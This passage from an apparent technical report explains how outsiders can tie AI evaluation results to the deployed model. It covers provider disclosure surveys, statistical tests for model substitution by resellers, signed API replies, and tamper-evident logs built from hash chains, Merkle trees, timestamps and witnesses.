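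Someone who tests a model over an API should record the full snapshot name, the provider and endpoint, the time of each request, and the whole reply, including any version fields. An investigator can then compare the test with the provider's release notes or, with legal powers, its internal deployment logs, though these records don't prove which system answered.

### What providers disclose

*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) measures how far outsiders can connect a published evaluation to the system they are using. It defines a silent update as a change that materially affects users and is not publicly disclosed. The paper scores nine companies that offer their own models over an API (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21) on 29 questions. It also scores seven hosts that run other companies' models, using four more questions.

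The researchers relied only on what an outsider can see, such as documentation, terms of service and ordinary API replies, and used archived web pages to reconstruct what providers had published up to a year earlier. One person assigned all the scores, and a co-author then checked whether the more than 270 entries of evidence justified them. The co-author did not rescore the providers, so the paper has no measure of how often two raters would agree. When every provider scored zero on a question, the researchers searched specifically for counterexamples.

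| What outsiders can find | Providers |
|---|---|
| Model names with a version or date | 9 of 9 |
| Safety results with numbers | 7 of 9 |
| Documentation of a fixed snapshot that customers can request | 5 of 9 |
| List of which snapshot each alias points to | 2 of 9 |
| Safety evaluation that names the exact snapshot tested | 1 of 9, in part |
| Way to match an API reply to the evaluation of that system | 0 of 9 |
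| Content policy tied to a model version | 0 of 9 |

The average score was 16.4 out of 37 points. The paper gives the number of providers that document changes in a model's behaviour as both three and four. It also calls Cohere the highest scorer, although OpenAI has more points and Cohere leads only on percentage, because two questions about chatbots don't apply to it. Neither inconsistency affects the main finding. It matters more that the one provider that names the snapshot it tested counts as a full success in the totals.

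Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.7 states that the evaluations used the final released snapshot, but some results for dangerous abilities are the highest score across several internal snapshots, including versions without safeguards. Using the highest score makes sense for estimating the worst a model could do, but it may not be the score of the model that customers get.

GPT-5 is an example of the more common problem. OpenAI's forty-page report gives safety scores for `gpt-5-thinking` and `gpt-5-main`, while the API offers dated snapshots such as `gpt-5-2025-08-07`. The report doesn't specify which snapshot produced the scores. An auditor can request a fixed version and read a detailed evaluation, but can't confirm that the evaluation was run on that version. OpenAI could have fixed this by naming the snapshot in the report.

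The name `deepseek-chat` pointed to a succession of models, with ten documented releases over nineteen months. A score recorded under that name alone could belong to any of them. Abraham and Bucknall treat this as a clear example of the danger, but the updates weren't silent by their own definition, because DeepSeek published the changes. A reader who knows the date of a test can look up the release. In April 2026 DeepSeek announced that it would withdraw the name on 24 July.

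DeepSeek's notes also show that a company's website and API can serve different models. DeepSeek gave a later version of V4 Flash, 0731, new post-training (the stage that shapes how a model responds) but kept its structure and size the same. It upgraded the API but didn't change the models in its app or on its website. Abraham and Bucknall report that none of the seven companies with both an API and a chatbot discloses which dated snapshot the chatbot uses.

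The same model can also differ between hosts. Microsoft's Azure applies a default content filter that OpenAI's own API doesn't have. Of the seven hosts, only Together AI publishes the precision at which it runs each model. Anthropic withdrew Claude 3 Haiku from its own API in April 2026, but Amazon's Bedrock service listed it for another 143 days. This gave evaluators more time to repeat old tests, though Bedrock may have used different filters and settings.

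All these counts measure what providers disclose. They don't show how often providers change systems silently, or whether any provider has served a different model from the one it tested. Meta's score of 8, the lowest, partly reflects an API that had a waiting list during some of the study.

### A deployment named by its hash

Replicate, one of the hosts, identifies each deployment by a hash of its content and keeps old versions available under their hashes. An evaluator can record the hash on the day of a test and request exactly that version a year later. Abraham and Bucknall take this as evidence that providers could bind evaluations to deployments if they chose to. Replicate's approach is unusual, but they give it three points out of four, the same as Bedrock and Azure, because the relevant question gives credit for any fixed identifier.

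They also write that the evaluator can later verify that the system is identical bit for bit, but an evaluator who only sends requests can't do this. The evaluator specifies a hash and Replicate looks up the files, but no one outside sees which files the machine loads. Anyone who obtains the files can check them against the hash, so Replicate can't quietly give an old name to new content, but a dishonest host could still run something else and return the expected hash.

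A developer with secret weights could use the same method. It would publish a salted digest of its weights, system prompt and filter settings in the evaluation report, and return the same digest with every reply. Customers would then at least know which evaluation the provider claims applies to the system they are using.

### Detecting a different model from its answers

Outsiders can also test whether two endpoints behave alike. Asked to pick a random number, a language model tends to favour certain numbers, and different models have different favourites. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, turned this into a cheap test for resellers:

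1. Write five questions that each ask the model to choose from a short list of letters, numbers or colours.
2. Put each question 1,000 times to an endpoint that the tester trusts, usually the developer's own, and count the answers. The tester can reuse these counts.
3. Put each question 50 times to the suspect endpoint, with the same settings, for 250 requests in total.
4. For each question, calculate how likely a difference at least this large would be if both endpoints ran the same system. This probability is the *p-value*.
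5. Combine the five p-values into one, and raise an alarm if it is 0.05 or less.

Suppose 600 of the trusted endpoint's 1,000 answers are 7, and 15 of the suspect's 50 are. If both ran the same system, the best estimate of how often it picks 7 would be 615 times in 1,050, so about 29 of the suspect's answers should have been 7. The test adds up (observed − expected)² / expected over both endpoints and both outcomes, 7 and not 7. The total is 17.7, which gives a p-value of about 0.00003. The method rounds any p-value below 0.0001 up to 0.0001, so it would report 0.0001 here.

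Now suppose the other four questions reveal no difference and each has a p-value of 0.5. The plain average of the five would be 0.4, and the tester would miss the substitution. Miao and colleagues instead calculate

T = (1/5) × Σ tan[π(0.5 − pⱼ)], and then p = 0.5 − arctan(T)/π

A p-value of 0.5 adds nothing to T, while one of 0.0001 adds about 637. The combined p-value is 0.0005, so a single revealing question is enough to make the combined result significant.

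They tried the method on 16 models, with each posing as every other. For the four models whose costs they analysed, the test was right more than 99.5% of the time with 250 requests. This average covers 15 substitutes and one honest endpoint, so the false-alarm rate could still be as high as 8%. At the intended rate of 5%, a customer who ran the test daily would get about 18 false alarms a year. Each test costs between 0.3 and 4.8 US cents, and collecting the trusted answers costs at most 96 cents.

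An alarm means that the systems behave differently, but their weights may still be the same. When the team kept the model but changed its settings, the test often raised an alarm. Instructions about the style or format of answers set it off in 99% to 100% of tests of DeepSeek's model, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed at least 69% of the time after minor changes. A reseller could also recognise the five questions, especially when each is asked 50 times, and send only those to the genuine model.

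This method needs a trusted endpoint, so it can catch a reseller but not the developer. If the model's weights are public, the tester can run the model privately and use that as the reference. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) does this with ordinary prompts, which are harder for a provider to recognise as tests. It calculates how surprising each reply would be if the claimed model had written it. Honest hosts use different temperatures and other settings, which make all the replies more or less surprising together, so the method first finds the temperature that best fits the whole batch. It then counts the replies that remain very surprising and raises an alarm if there are more than an honest host would plausibly produce.

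The method is meant to catch a host that uses a cheaper model for only some requests. With 200 requests, its false alarm rate was at most 6.9% for each of 26 apparently honest endpoints. When a substitute wrote 10% of the replies, the method detected it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 combinations of substitute and type of request. It almost always missed one substitution, in which the developer's own platform supplied an older release, Qwen3.6-27B, in place of Qwen3.8-27B. Tests with long replies caught this at most 7% of the time, even when the older model wrote a quarter of the replies. Endpoints that stored weights in four bits also passed tests with short replies, so low precision can go undetected too.

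A tester who can't see the weights and has no other trusted endpoint can still compare a system with its own earlier outputs. Chauvin and colleagues look for prompts on which a model's two most likely first words are almost exactly tied. At temperature zero, a model should give the same word every time, but on these prompts tiny numerical differences between runs can change which word it picks. A slight change to the weights usually breaks the tie, and one of the words stops appearing. To find such prompts, they send random short inputs three times each and keep those that produce different answers. They then sample each of five prompts 50 times as a reference, and three times at each later check.

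Three samples of one prompt would be too few, because when two words are exactly tied, even an unchanged model gives the same word three times in a row with probability 2 × (1/2)³, or one in four. Chauvin and colleagues therefore average over the five prompts and, in a 23-day trial on 53 commercial endpoints, counted only changes that lasted at least four days. They found 8 such changes, and Together AI's public notes confirm one of them, in which the host had redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different model with 14 billion. Hourly checks would cost about 52 cents per endpoint per year. In a later survey, between a fifth and a quarter of the 131 endpoints yielded no suitable prompt, so the method doesn't work on them.

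An evaluator could collect these reference samples on the day of a test and list them in the manifest with the transcripts. A verifier who repeated the prompts a month later would then have some evidence of whether the system had changed since it scored 0.62, although a harmless software update could also break a tie. Providers' terms of service may restrict this kind of testing. Abraham and Bucknall judge that six of the nine providers restrict benchmarking in their terms. Only Cohere prohibits it outright, while the other five have clauses against building competing products that might extend to it.

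### Responses signed by the provider

*AEX* (Guan, 2026) proposes an addition to existing APIs that has the provider sign each reply. The signature covers two digests, one of the customer's request and one of the reply. Both digests use the JSON Canonicalization Scheme and a tag for the type of data. The customer can include a random value in the request, which acts as a salt and helps expose a reused signature.

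The customer checks the signature and both digests. If a reply arrives in pieces, the signature also fixes the number and order of the pieces, so the customer can detect a missing ending. Companies between the customer and the provider sometimes have good reasons to alter a request or reply, such as removing personal details. Each company can add a signed receipt that links the digest before its change to the digest after it.

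If an outside evaluator had tested the model in the running example over an API, these signatures would protect all 200 replies in the transcripts from later edits by anyone without the provider's key. They would also expose some dishonest resellers. If a customer insists on the developer's signature over the complete request, a reseller can't pass off another company's model as the developer's, because the reseller lacks the developer's key. It also can't substitute a cheaper model from the same developer, because the model name in the signed request would no longer match the one the customer asked for.

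Guan states that the signature doesn't prove which weights the provider used or that the provider added no hidden instructions. A provider can run a cheaper model, put the expensive model's name in the signed reply, and still pass every check. The customer would then hold a signed false statement, which could matter in court if internal records later revealed the switch. Guan has tested the design only with a simulated provider on a single computer, where checking a simple reply took about half a millisecond.

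### Why providers change systems and withhold details

Providers have good reasons to change a system quickly. Chauvin and colleagues list safety updates, cost and infrastructure. If somebody publishes a prompt that gets past a model's safeguards, the provider may want a new filter running within hours, and a rule requiring a full evaluation first would leave the weakness open until the evaluation was finished. Routing also has ordinary uses, such as keeping a service available. Anthropic says that some endpoints on Amazon's and Google's clouds route requests dynamically for maximum availability, and that snapshots with the same date are identical on every platform. Keeping every old snapshot available would tie up expensive hardware for a few users.

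Secrecy about filters and system prompts can also be reasonable, since a detailed description helps people evade them and competitors copy them. Other motives for secrecy serve the provider more than its users. Abraham and Bucknall expect companies to resist disclosure rules because the rules raise compliance costs, expose companies to more audits and reduce their freedom to make changes.

Their own proposal would require more of a provider when a change has larger effects. The provider would log any change to a component, such as a filter or system prompt, within a fixed period. It would update its documentation if the system's answers to a large set of prompts drifted beyond a threshold, and repeat the full evaluation only if the system's abilities or refusals changed substantially. A provider could then deploy a new filter immediately and log it afterwards. The thresholds are only illustrative,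 and a provider could tune its system to stay within them on the chosen prompts while its answers to other prompts changed.

Salted digests would partly resolve the objection about secrecy. The provider could publish one, with the date, each time it changed its system prompt, and reveal the text and the salt only to a regulator. The regulator would still need access to the provider's machines, or evidence from hardware attestation or provable inference, to confirm that the provider used that prompt with those weights.

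## Chains and trees that expose edits to past entries

A lab that tests models regularly can keep its records in a log and add an entry after each test. A log that includes individual answers may have millions of entries, too many for a customer to write down a digest of each. If the lab links the entries, the customer needs only one digest, the *log head*, which will no longer match the log if any entry made so far is changed. The simplest way to link entries is a hash chain. A Merkle tree takes more code, but lets a verifier check one entry without reading the rest of the log.

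### A chain of eight entries

Suppose the log has eight entries, e1 to e8, and each is a results record in canonical form. Entry six is the record with 124 correct answers. In a *hash chain*, the lab computes each new head from the previous head and the new entry:

cᵢ = H(cᵢ₋₁ ‖ eᵢ)

The lab and its verifiers agree on the starting value c0 in advance. Kao, for example, uses all zeros. The last three steps are:

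```
c6 = H(c5 ‖ e6)      e6 reads 124
c7 = H(c6 ‖ e7)
c8 = H(c7 ‖ e8)      the log head
```

The lab stores each digest next to its entry. Each digest depends on the one before, so c8 depends on all eight entries and their order.

To check an entry, a verifier hashes it together with the stored digest before it and compares the result with the entry's own stored digest. If the employee changes 124 to 142 in e6, the check on entry six fails. The employee can replace c6 with the digest of the altered data, but then the check on entry seven fails, because the lab computed c7 from the old c6. Each repair moves the failure one entry along:

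| What the employee has replaced | Check on entry 6 | Check on entry 7 | Check on entry 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| e6 | fails | passes | passes |
| e6 and c6 | passes | fails | passes |
| e6, c6 and c7 | passes | passes | fails |
| e6, c6, c7 and c8 | passes | passes | passes |

A chain therefore exposes an edit by an employee who can change an entry but can't rewrite all the digests after it. The operator, or anyone else who controls the storage, can still edit an entry and make every internal check pass with three hash calculations.

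### Recomputing the chain or cutting it short

After the last repair, the log ends in a new head, c8′, and nothing in the log shows that the head was ever different. But if the customer wrote down c8, the lab can no longer produce eight entries that lead to it. The edit changes c6, c7 and c8, so anyone who holds the original c6, c7 or c8 can detect it, but someone who holds only c5, which is unchanged, can't. A head protects only the entries that were in the log when its holder received it, so detection depends on who holds the heads and how often they get new ones.

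Kao proves that two different lists of entries can produce the same head only if someone finds a collision in the hash function. The proof misses one case, in which the lists have different lengths and a forger finds data whose digest is the all-zero starting value. Finding such data is also infeasible with a sound hash function, and storing the number of entries with each head rules out the case.

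The operator can also cut off the end of the chain. Deleting entries six to eight and their digests leaves a valid chain of five entries that ends in c5, without any hash calculations. The lab could then repeat the test until it got 142 correct answers and log that result as the new entry six. Deleting only the original entry six would break the link to entry seven, so the chain exposes a deletion in the middle unless the operator recomputes the later digests. Again, only someone who holds c6 or a later head, or who knows that the log once had more than five entries, can tell that anything is missing.

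### The same entries in a tree

To build a *Merkle tree*, the lab hashes each entry, then hashes the digests in pairs, and repeats this until one digest remains. In the diagram below, m6 is the digest of entry six, m56 covers entries five and six, and r8 is the head of the whole log of eight entries:

```
                     r8
              /              \
         m1234                m5678
        /     \              /     \
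     m12       m34        m56       m78
    /   \     /   \      /   \     /   \
   m1   m2   m3   m4    m5   m6   m7   m8
```

Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, in *RFC 9162*, give exact rules for such a tree. Their document describes an experimental protocol for logging website certificates and isn't an internet standard, but they note that the same mechanism could log any kind of data. A program puts the byte 00 in front of an entry before hashing it, and the byte 01 in front of a pair of digests:

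```
m6  = H(00 ‖ e6)
m56 = H(01 ‖ m5 ‖ m6)
```

These prefixes are an example of domain separation. Without them, a log of four entries, each made up of two digests such as m5 ‖ m6, could have the same head as the real log of eight entries.

When the number of entries isn't a power of two, the left branch takes the largest power of two smaller than the total, and the right branch takes the rest. A log of six entries has four on the left and two on the right, so its head is r6 = H(01 ‖ m1234 ‖ m56). Some other designs copy the last digest when a level has an odd number of them. Under that rule, a log of seven entries has the same head as a log of eight in which the last entry appears twice. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* describes a prototype that copies digests this way but signs the number of entries with the head, which distinguishes the two logs.

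### Proving that entry six is in the log

The customer has r8 and wants to check that the record with 124 correct answers is entry six. The lab sends the record and an *inclusion proof*, which consists of the digests m5, m78 and m1234. Each is 32 bytes long, so the proof takes 96 bytes. The customer computes:

```
m6    = H(00 ‖ e6)
m56   = H(01 ‖ m5 ‖ m6)
m5678 = H(01 ‖ m56 ‖ m78)
r8    = H(01 ‖ m1234 ‖ m5678)
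```

The customer uses the entry's position to work out whether each digest from the proof goes on the left or the right. If the last result equals the r8 they already have, the record is in the log at that position. If the lab had sent a record that reads 142, m6 would be different, and so would m56, m5678 and the final result.

The customer never sees the other seven entries, which is useful if they concern other customers. But the proof contains m5, the digest of the neighbouring record, so the lab should add a random salt to each entry to keep customers from guessing the other scores.

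### Proving that the log has only grown

An inclusion proof is valid for only one head. Suppose the customer received r6 on the day of the test, when the log had six entries. The lab later changes 124 to 142, rebuilds the tree and publishes a new head for eight entries. It can then give a valid inclusion proof for the altered record under the new head. The customer therefore has to check that the new head extends the old one before relying on it.

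The lab shows this with a *consistency proof*. To get from size six to size eight, it sends m56, m78 and m1234, again 96 bytes. The customer uses them to recompute both heads:

```
r6 = H(01 ‖ m1234 ‖ m56)
r8 = H(01 ‖ m1234 ‖ H(01 ‖ m56 ‖ m78))
```

Both calculations use the same m1234 and m56, so if the first gives the old head and the second gives the new head, the two versions of the log have the same first six entries. The edit would change the digest for entries five and six, so the lab would have to find a collision to supply one m56 that works in both calculations. The proof fails for the same reason if the lab has cut the log back to five entries and then added three others.

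A customer whose latest head predates the test can't use it to detect the edit, just as c5 can't be used to detect it in a chain. The consistency proof contains no entries, so a regulator could check every week, without reading any of a confidential log, that the log has only grown.

### From time-stamping to public logs

*How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (Haber and Stornetta, 1991) proposes a digital equivalent of a laboratory notebook, whose numbered, sewn-in pages make it hard to insert or remove an entry. Clients send digests of their documents to a time-stamping service. Each client receives a certificate that includes details of the previous request, and then learns who made the next one. Anyone who doubts a certificate can ask the next client for theirs and continue along the chain. Because many people hold parts of the chain, the service can cheat only by preparing a fake chain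 longer than any challenger would check.

If a trustworthy certificate occurs only once in every N documents, this kind of check can take N steps. In *Improving the Efficiency and Reliability of Digital Time-Stamping*, Bayer, Haber and Stornetta (1992) used trees to reduce this to about log₂ N steps. They suggested printing the top digest in a newspaper every day, because libraries would keep copies that would be hard to alter.

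Each of these trees covered a fixed batch of documents. Crosby and Wallach designed a tree that an untrusted operator could keep adding to. They tested it on 4 million events from thirteen servers, replayed 20 times to make a log of 80 million. Proving that a randomly chosen event was in the log took 3,100 bytes on average. With a chain, the proof would have needed about 40 million digests, or 800 MB, because the link between an event and the head runs through every later event.

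The 3,100 bytes cover one event under one head. This is more than a minimal proof needs, because the prototype also sends digests along the path to the newest event and stores 20 bytes of search information with each 20-byte digest. An inclusion proof under RFC 9162 would need at most 27 digests for a log of this size, or 864 bytes with SHA-256. Showing that two heads agree requires a separate proof, which took between 1,200 and 2,500 bytes in tests of the prototype.

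Certificate Transparency applies the same idea to the certificates that browsers use to check whether they have reached the real website, which are issued by companies called certificate authorities. Until 2013, an authority could issue a false certificate for somebody's website, by mistake or after a break-in, and the owner might never find out. Authorities now submit their certificates to public logs, and each log is a Merkle tree whose operator regularly signs the head. Website owners can watch the logs for certificates they didn't ask for. This makes it hard to issue a false certificate secretly, although the logs don't stop anyone from issuing one.

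The system works largely because browsers enforce it. According to *Reflections on a Year of Sunlight* (McPherrin, 2025), browsers generally reject a certificate unless it comes with proof that logs have accepted it, so certificates from an authority that skipped the logs would be useless. AI evaluations have no equivalent enforcement. A lab that leaves a bad result out of its log can still publish the good ones, unless customers or regulators refuse to accept scores that are not in the log.

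Running a log of this kind has also become cheaper. Newer logs store the tree as ordinary files of up to 256 digests or entries, which anyone can download and copy. McPherrin cites an estimate of about $10,000 a year to run one on a single server. Let's Encrypt, a certificate authority that runs several logs, planned to shut down its logs of the older type in February 2026 (Aas, 2025, *End of Life Plan for RFC 6962 Certificate Transparency Logs*).

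### When an entry counts as written

A crash can also cut off the end of a log. Operating systems usually keep new data in memory for a while before writing it to disk, so a power failure may erase the last few entries and leave a valid shorter chain. If entry six is among the lost entries and the lab has already given the customer a receipt for it, the lab will look as if it deleted the entry on purpose.

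RuntimeGuard-AI, the prototype in *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System*, makes this risk explicit. It checks each request to an AI system against a policy, records the decision, and returns a signed receipt that shows whether the record is *durable*, meaning it should survive a crash. In buffered mode, it hands the record to the operating system and returns a receipt marked as not durable. In its two synchronised modes, it waits for the operating system to confirm that the data is in permanent storage before returning the receipt.

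If a write fails, the program stops accepting requests, because continuing would leave a gap in the numbering. When it restarts, it removes a half-written final record but won't open a log in which a complete record is damaged or a number is missing. If the program crashes after the record reaches the disk but before the client gets the receipt, the client may repeat the request. The program then returns the original decision without logging it again.

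The prototype ran on one computer with four worker threads and prompts of 2,048 bytes:

| Mode | Median delay | Requests per second |
|---|---|---|
| Policy check with no record | 0.0009 ms | 1,717,597 |
| Buffered | 0.14 ms | 27,193 |
| Synchronised, data only | 16.0 ms | 240 |
| Synchronised, full | 16.0 ms | 244 |

The program is more than 110 times slower when it waits for the disk than when it buffers. Much of the 16-millisecond delay is spent in a queue, because the program writes records one at a time to keep them in order. The delay is about 4 milliseconds with one worker and 32 with eight, while the number of requests per second barely changes.

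Storing 242 records a second is fast enough for an evaluation. The 200 answers in the running example take less than a second to store, and language models usually need much longer to write them. A million answers would take 69 minutes, compared with 37 seconds in buffered mode. A lab with that many could write them in batches and wait for the disk once per batch, as long as it sends no receipts for a batch until that batch is on disk.

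The durable mark is only as reliable as the disk and the software that controls it, and doesn't mean a second copy exists. The design also doesn't cover attacks in which someone restores an older copy of the whole log, which has the same effect as deleting its most recent entries.

Designers of certificate logs faced the same choice. In the original design, a log can return a signed promise at once and add the certificate to the tree later, conventionally within 24 hours. Let's Encrypt's *Introducing Sunlight, a CT implementation built for scalability* (2024) reports several incidents and near misses in which a log stopped working before adding certificates it had promised to include. Sunlight adds each batch of certificates to the tree before sending receipts for them, so submitters wait slightly longer.

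During an overload in August 2026, one Sunlight log took up to 80 seconds to answer and refused most submissions for 30 minutes, but it lost none that it had accepted (Valsorda, 2026, *Tuscolo2026h2 write-path degradation on August 9th*). An overloaded evaluation log should likewise refuse records rather than accept and lose them, because a harness can keep a refused record and try again but may delete its only copy of an accepted one. This design still depends on storage that never loses writes or returns to an earlier state, as Sunlight's documentation warns operators.

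### Entries of a fixed size

The length of an entry can reveal something about its content even if the lab encrypts the text. In a test of dangerous abilities, a refusal may take one line and a full answer several pages, so an outsider who sees only the entries' sizes could guess which questions the model answered. Kao gives the example of medical logs, where a large record may indicate a scan or a long clinical note.

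Kao's remedy is to make every entry the same size. Each entry is a signed list of digests with a fixed number of fields, and the lab can link the entries in a chain or a tree. Kao has found 8 to 12 fields sufficient for most clinical and pharmaceutical work. With 32-byte digests and a 64-byte signature, an entry takes 320 bytes with 8 fields or 448 with 12, whether it describes a one-word answer or an hour-long transcript.

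In tests with artificial data, creating an entry took 28.4 microseconds on one processor core, much less time than waiting for a disk. Kao estimates that a million entries take up a few gigabytes. The fields and signatures make up less than half a gigabyte of that, so the estimate seems to allow generously for other data.

The log alone no longer shows the score. The lab has to keep the actual records elsewhere, because they can't be recovered from the digests. Even with fixed-size entries, outsiders can count the entries and see which tests used the same model, since the same model version always has the same digest in that field. Kao's basic method doesn't add salts, so outsiders can also guess the scores. Adding a fresh salt to each field would prevent both the matching and the guessing, but the lab would then have to store the salts and give them to auditors.

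### Choosing between a chain and a tree

With only eight entries, a tree has almost no advantage. Suppose the lab builds its chain from the digests of the entries instead of the entries, so that a proof doesn't have to include their full text. To show that entry six leads to c8, the lab sends c5 and the digests of entries seven and eight. This takes 96 bytes, the same as the tree's inclusion proof. To show that c8 extends c6, it sends the last two digests, which take 64 bytes, compared with 96 for the tree.

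The difference becomes large as the log grows. With SHA-256, a proof for one randomly chosen entry has roughly the following size:

| Entries in the log | Chain, on average | Tree, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 144 bytes | 96 bytes |
| 1,000 | 16 kilobytes | 320 bytes |
| 1 million | 16 megabytes | 640 bytes |
| 80 million | 1.3 gigabytes | 864 bytes |

Crosby and Wallach consider chains feasible only for logs with few events, or where every auditor receives every event anyway. Many labs' evaluation logs fit that description. A lab that logs a few hundred tests a year can send an auditor the whole log, and a few lines of code can check a chain, which leaves less room for error. Bayer and colleagues also thought chains could be useful for laboratory notebooks and company accounts, where the exact order of the entries matters.

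A tree is worth the extra code if the log has millions of entries, or if many verifiers each need to check a few entries and shouldn't see the rest. *Right to History* (Zhang, 2026) uses a tree to log everything an AI agent does on its owner's computer, because proofs from a chain grow in proportion to the log. With 10,000 entries, an inclusion proof from the tree takes 448 bytes.

But Zhang acknowledges that someone with full control of the computer can change the stored data and rebuild the tree. This takes less work than forging a chain, because only the digests on the path from the entry to the head change. To alter the first of a million entries, a forger has to compute a million new digests in a chain but only 21 in a tree. The difference matters little in practice, since an ordinary computer can do either in seconds, and an outsider who holds a recent head can detect both.

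A lab can also combine the two structures. RuntimeGuard-AI groups its records into trees and links the trees in a chain. It built and signed a tree of 100,000 records in 97 milliseconds. In the running example, the lab could put the 200 marked answers into one tree and add the tree's head to a chain with one entry per test. An auditor would read the short chain in full and could then check any single answer with at most eight digests, or 256 bytes.

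## Signatures, timestamps and outside witnesses

An operator can change any entry in its log, recompute the digests and present the result as the original if no one else holds the log's head. Signatures, timestamps and outside witnesses make this progressively harder, because more people have to cheat for the edit to go undetected.

### What a signature adds, and what a stolen key allows

Suppose the customer holds c8 and the lab now presents a log that ends in c8′. The lab could claim that the customer copied the old head wrongly or made it up. If the lab signs each head together with the number of entries, the customer can show two different heads for eight entries, both signed by the lab. Only someone with the lab's private key could have produced those signatures. Signatures also protect the lab, because nobody else can forge a signed head while the lab keeps control of its key.

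As with a single signed record, an employee who controls the storage also needs the key to sign c8′, but the operator can sign it without anyone's help.

Someone who steals a lab's signing key can sign a false record and backdate it to the day of the test, because the signer chooses the date in an ordinary signature. Once the theft is known, verifiers can't distinguish genuine old signatures from backdated ones. A lab could also falsely report a theft to disown a record it regrets. If a server signs whatever the lab's software sends it, an employee with access to that software can get a false record signed without stealing the key.

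Sigstore avoids long-lived keys. A signer logs in with an existing account, for example at Google or GitHub, and receives a short-lived certificate for a new key. But as Sigstore's *Threat Model* explains, anyone who takes over the account can sign whatever that account is trusted to sign. The owner can discover the misuse only by checking Sigstore's public log of certificates for unexpected entries.

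### Keys that change after every entry

In the late 1990s, Bruce Schneier and John Kelsey described a way to protect old entries even if an intruder takes over the logging machine. The machine starts with a secret key, a1, and a trusted auditor holds a copy. The machine uses each key for one entry, derives the next key from it with a one-way function, and erases the old one. In simplified form, the steps for entry six are:

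```
t6 = MAC(a6, c6)     stored next to entry six
a7 = H(a6)           then erase a6
```

A message authentication code (MAC) is a short tag that only someone with the key can compute. An intruder who arrives after entry eight finds only the key a9. They can write false entries from then on, but to change the 124 in entry six they would need a6, and they can't run H backwards to get it from a9. The auditor derives every key from a1 and checks every tag. As with a plain chain, the auditor also needs to know how many entries to expect.

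Such keys are called *forward-secure*. They protect the log only if the machine erases them. An operator who kept a1 can derive all eight keys, change entry six, and compute new digests and tags that pass the auditor's check. The auditor could do the same. Later schemes apply the idea to digital signatures, with one fixed public key that anyone can use to check entries. The auditor then can't forge entries, but an operator who kept the first private key still can. Forward-secure keys therefore help a lab guard against intruders and its own staff, but give a regulator little protection against the lab.

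### What a timestamp proves

A *timestamping authority* is an outside service that signs digests together with the time. Most use RFC 3161, an internet protocol from 2001, which works as follows:

1. The lab hashes its record and sends the authority the digest, the name of the hash function and a random number.
2. The authority checks that the digest has the right length for that function. It never receives the record.
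3. The authority signs a token that contains the digest, the time on its own clock, a serial number and the lab's random number.
4. The lab checks the signature, the digest and the random number, which rules out a replay of an old reply. It stores the token with the record.
5. A verifier later hashes the record, compares the result with the digest in the token, and checks the authority's signature and certificate.

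To backdate an altered record, the lab needs a dishonest authority or the authority's stolen key. Otherwise it can only get a token with a later date, so the verifier has to compare the token's date with the date of the test. If the test ended in March and the token is from June, someone could have edited the record in between.

A timestamp token shows that a record existed by a certain time, but not how long before then it was created. A lab could timestamp a two-year-old transcript today and present it as a test of the current model. To show that a record is recent, the lab has to include something nobody could have known earlier, such as that day's closing share prices, but it could also paste those prices into an old transcript. Using the unpredictable value as the seed that selects the test questions is more convincing, although a dishonest lab with old answers to every question could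 still reuse them.

Timestamps also limit the damage from a stolen key. If the lab knows that someone stole its key in May, verifiers can still accept signatures that an independent authority timestamped before then. Sigstore's system for distributing its own keys works this way, since it can mark a key as compromised from a given time.

A log's operator can also supply the time, but this is weaker evidence. Sigstore's *Security model* says that its log's operator could fake timestamps much more easily over short periods than over long ones. For instance, if outsiders collect a head once a day, the operator can give an entry a false time within that day without contradicting any head.

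### Publishing a digest

A lab that doesn't want to rely on an authority can publish a digest where many people keep copies. Bayer and colleagues suggested a newspaper, and a blockchain is an alternative. A service collects digests from many clients, builds a Merkle tree from them, and puts the top digest in a Bitcoin transaction. To replace that digest later, a forger would have to redo the computation behind its block and every later one, faster than the rest of the network adds new blocks.

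Bitcoin timestamps are imprecise because the network accepts blocks dated up to two hours in the future. They can show that a record existed in March, but not which of two runs on the same afternoon came first.

As with salted commitments, the lab could publish or timestamp digests of both the 124 record and the 142 record on the day of the test and later reveal whichever it prefers, even if the timestamping authority and the newspaper are honest.

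### Split views and the exchange of heads

The lab can do the same with a whole log. It keeps two logs whose first five entries are identical, but entry six contains 124 in one and 142 in the other. It gives the regulator the head r8 and the customer the head r8′, and adds later entries to both logs. Each verifier receives valid inclusion and consistency proofs for as long as the lab maintains both histories. This is called a *split view*, and neither verifier can detect it alone.

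If the regulator and the customer compare their heads, they will have two different signed heads for the same number of entries, which proves that the lab cheated. If instead the customer's head covers ten entries and the regulator's covers eight, they can ask the lab for a consistency proof between the two, which the lab won't be able to produce.

This exchange of heads is called *gossip*. It requires verifiers to find each other and keep in touch, and a lab's customers may be competitors who would rather not disclose that they are customers. *Think Global, Act Local* (2020) considers direct communication between users too hard to implement and scale, and relies on witnesses instead. Another option is to send every entry to two logs, but *Software Distribution Transparency and Auditability* (2017) points out that in the setting it studies, the same group would run both, so a group willing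 to fork one could also fork the other.

### What a witness checks

A witness countersigns a log head only if it extends the last head the witness countersigned for that log. The *Transparency Log Witness Protocol* specifies the exchange. Suppose the witness last countersigned r6. The lab sends r8, the old size of six, and a consistency proof. The witness checks that the lab signed r8, that six matches the size it has stored, and that the proof is valid. It then saves r8 and returns a timestamped countersignature. If the lab later submits r8′, the witness refuses because it already has a different head for eight entries.

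The witness must check the new size and save it in one uninterrupted step. Otherwise, two simultaneous requests for sizes seven and eight could both pass the check against size six. If the witness then saved size eight before size seven, its record would go back from eight to seven, and the lab could get a different entry eight countersigned.

A witness needs to store only one head per log, so an auditor, a university or a rival lab could do the job cheaply. Because the witness doesn't see the entries, it would countersign a log full of invented scores. Its first countersignature also proves little, because it has no earlier head to compare with the new one. The lab should therefore enrol witnesses before it runs important tests.

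When a log has witnesses, verifiers accept only heads that carry enough countersignatures. This blocks a split view before anyone relies on it, rather than revealing it afterwards, and verifiers don't have to contact each other.

A log can also give someone an old head. The regulator might keep receiving r5, which is genuine but omits the disappointing result in entry six. The protocol's designers list this as an unsolved problem for *monitors*, the people who read logs for suspicious entries. Checking the times on the countersignatures helps, since an honest witness that has countersigned r8 won't countersign r5 again. A regulator who rejects countersignatures more than a day old would soon notice that the lab could no longer get enough new ones for r5.

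### How many witnesses have to collude

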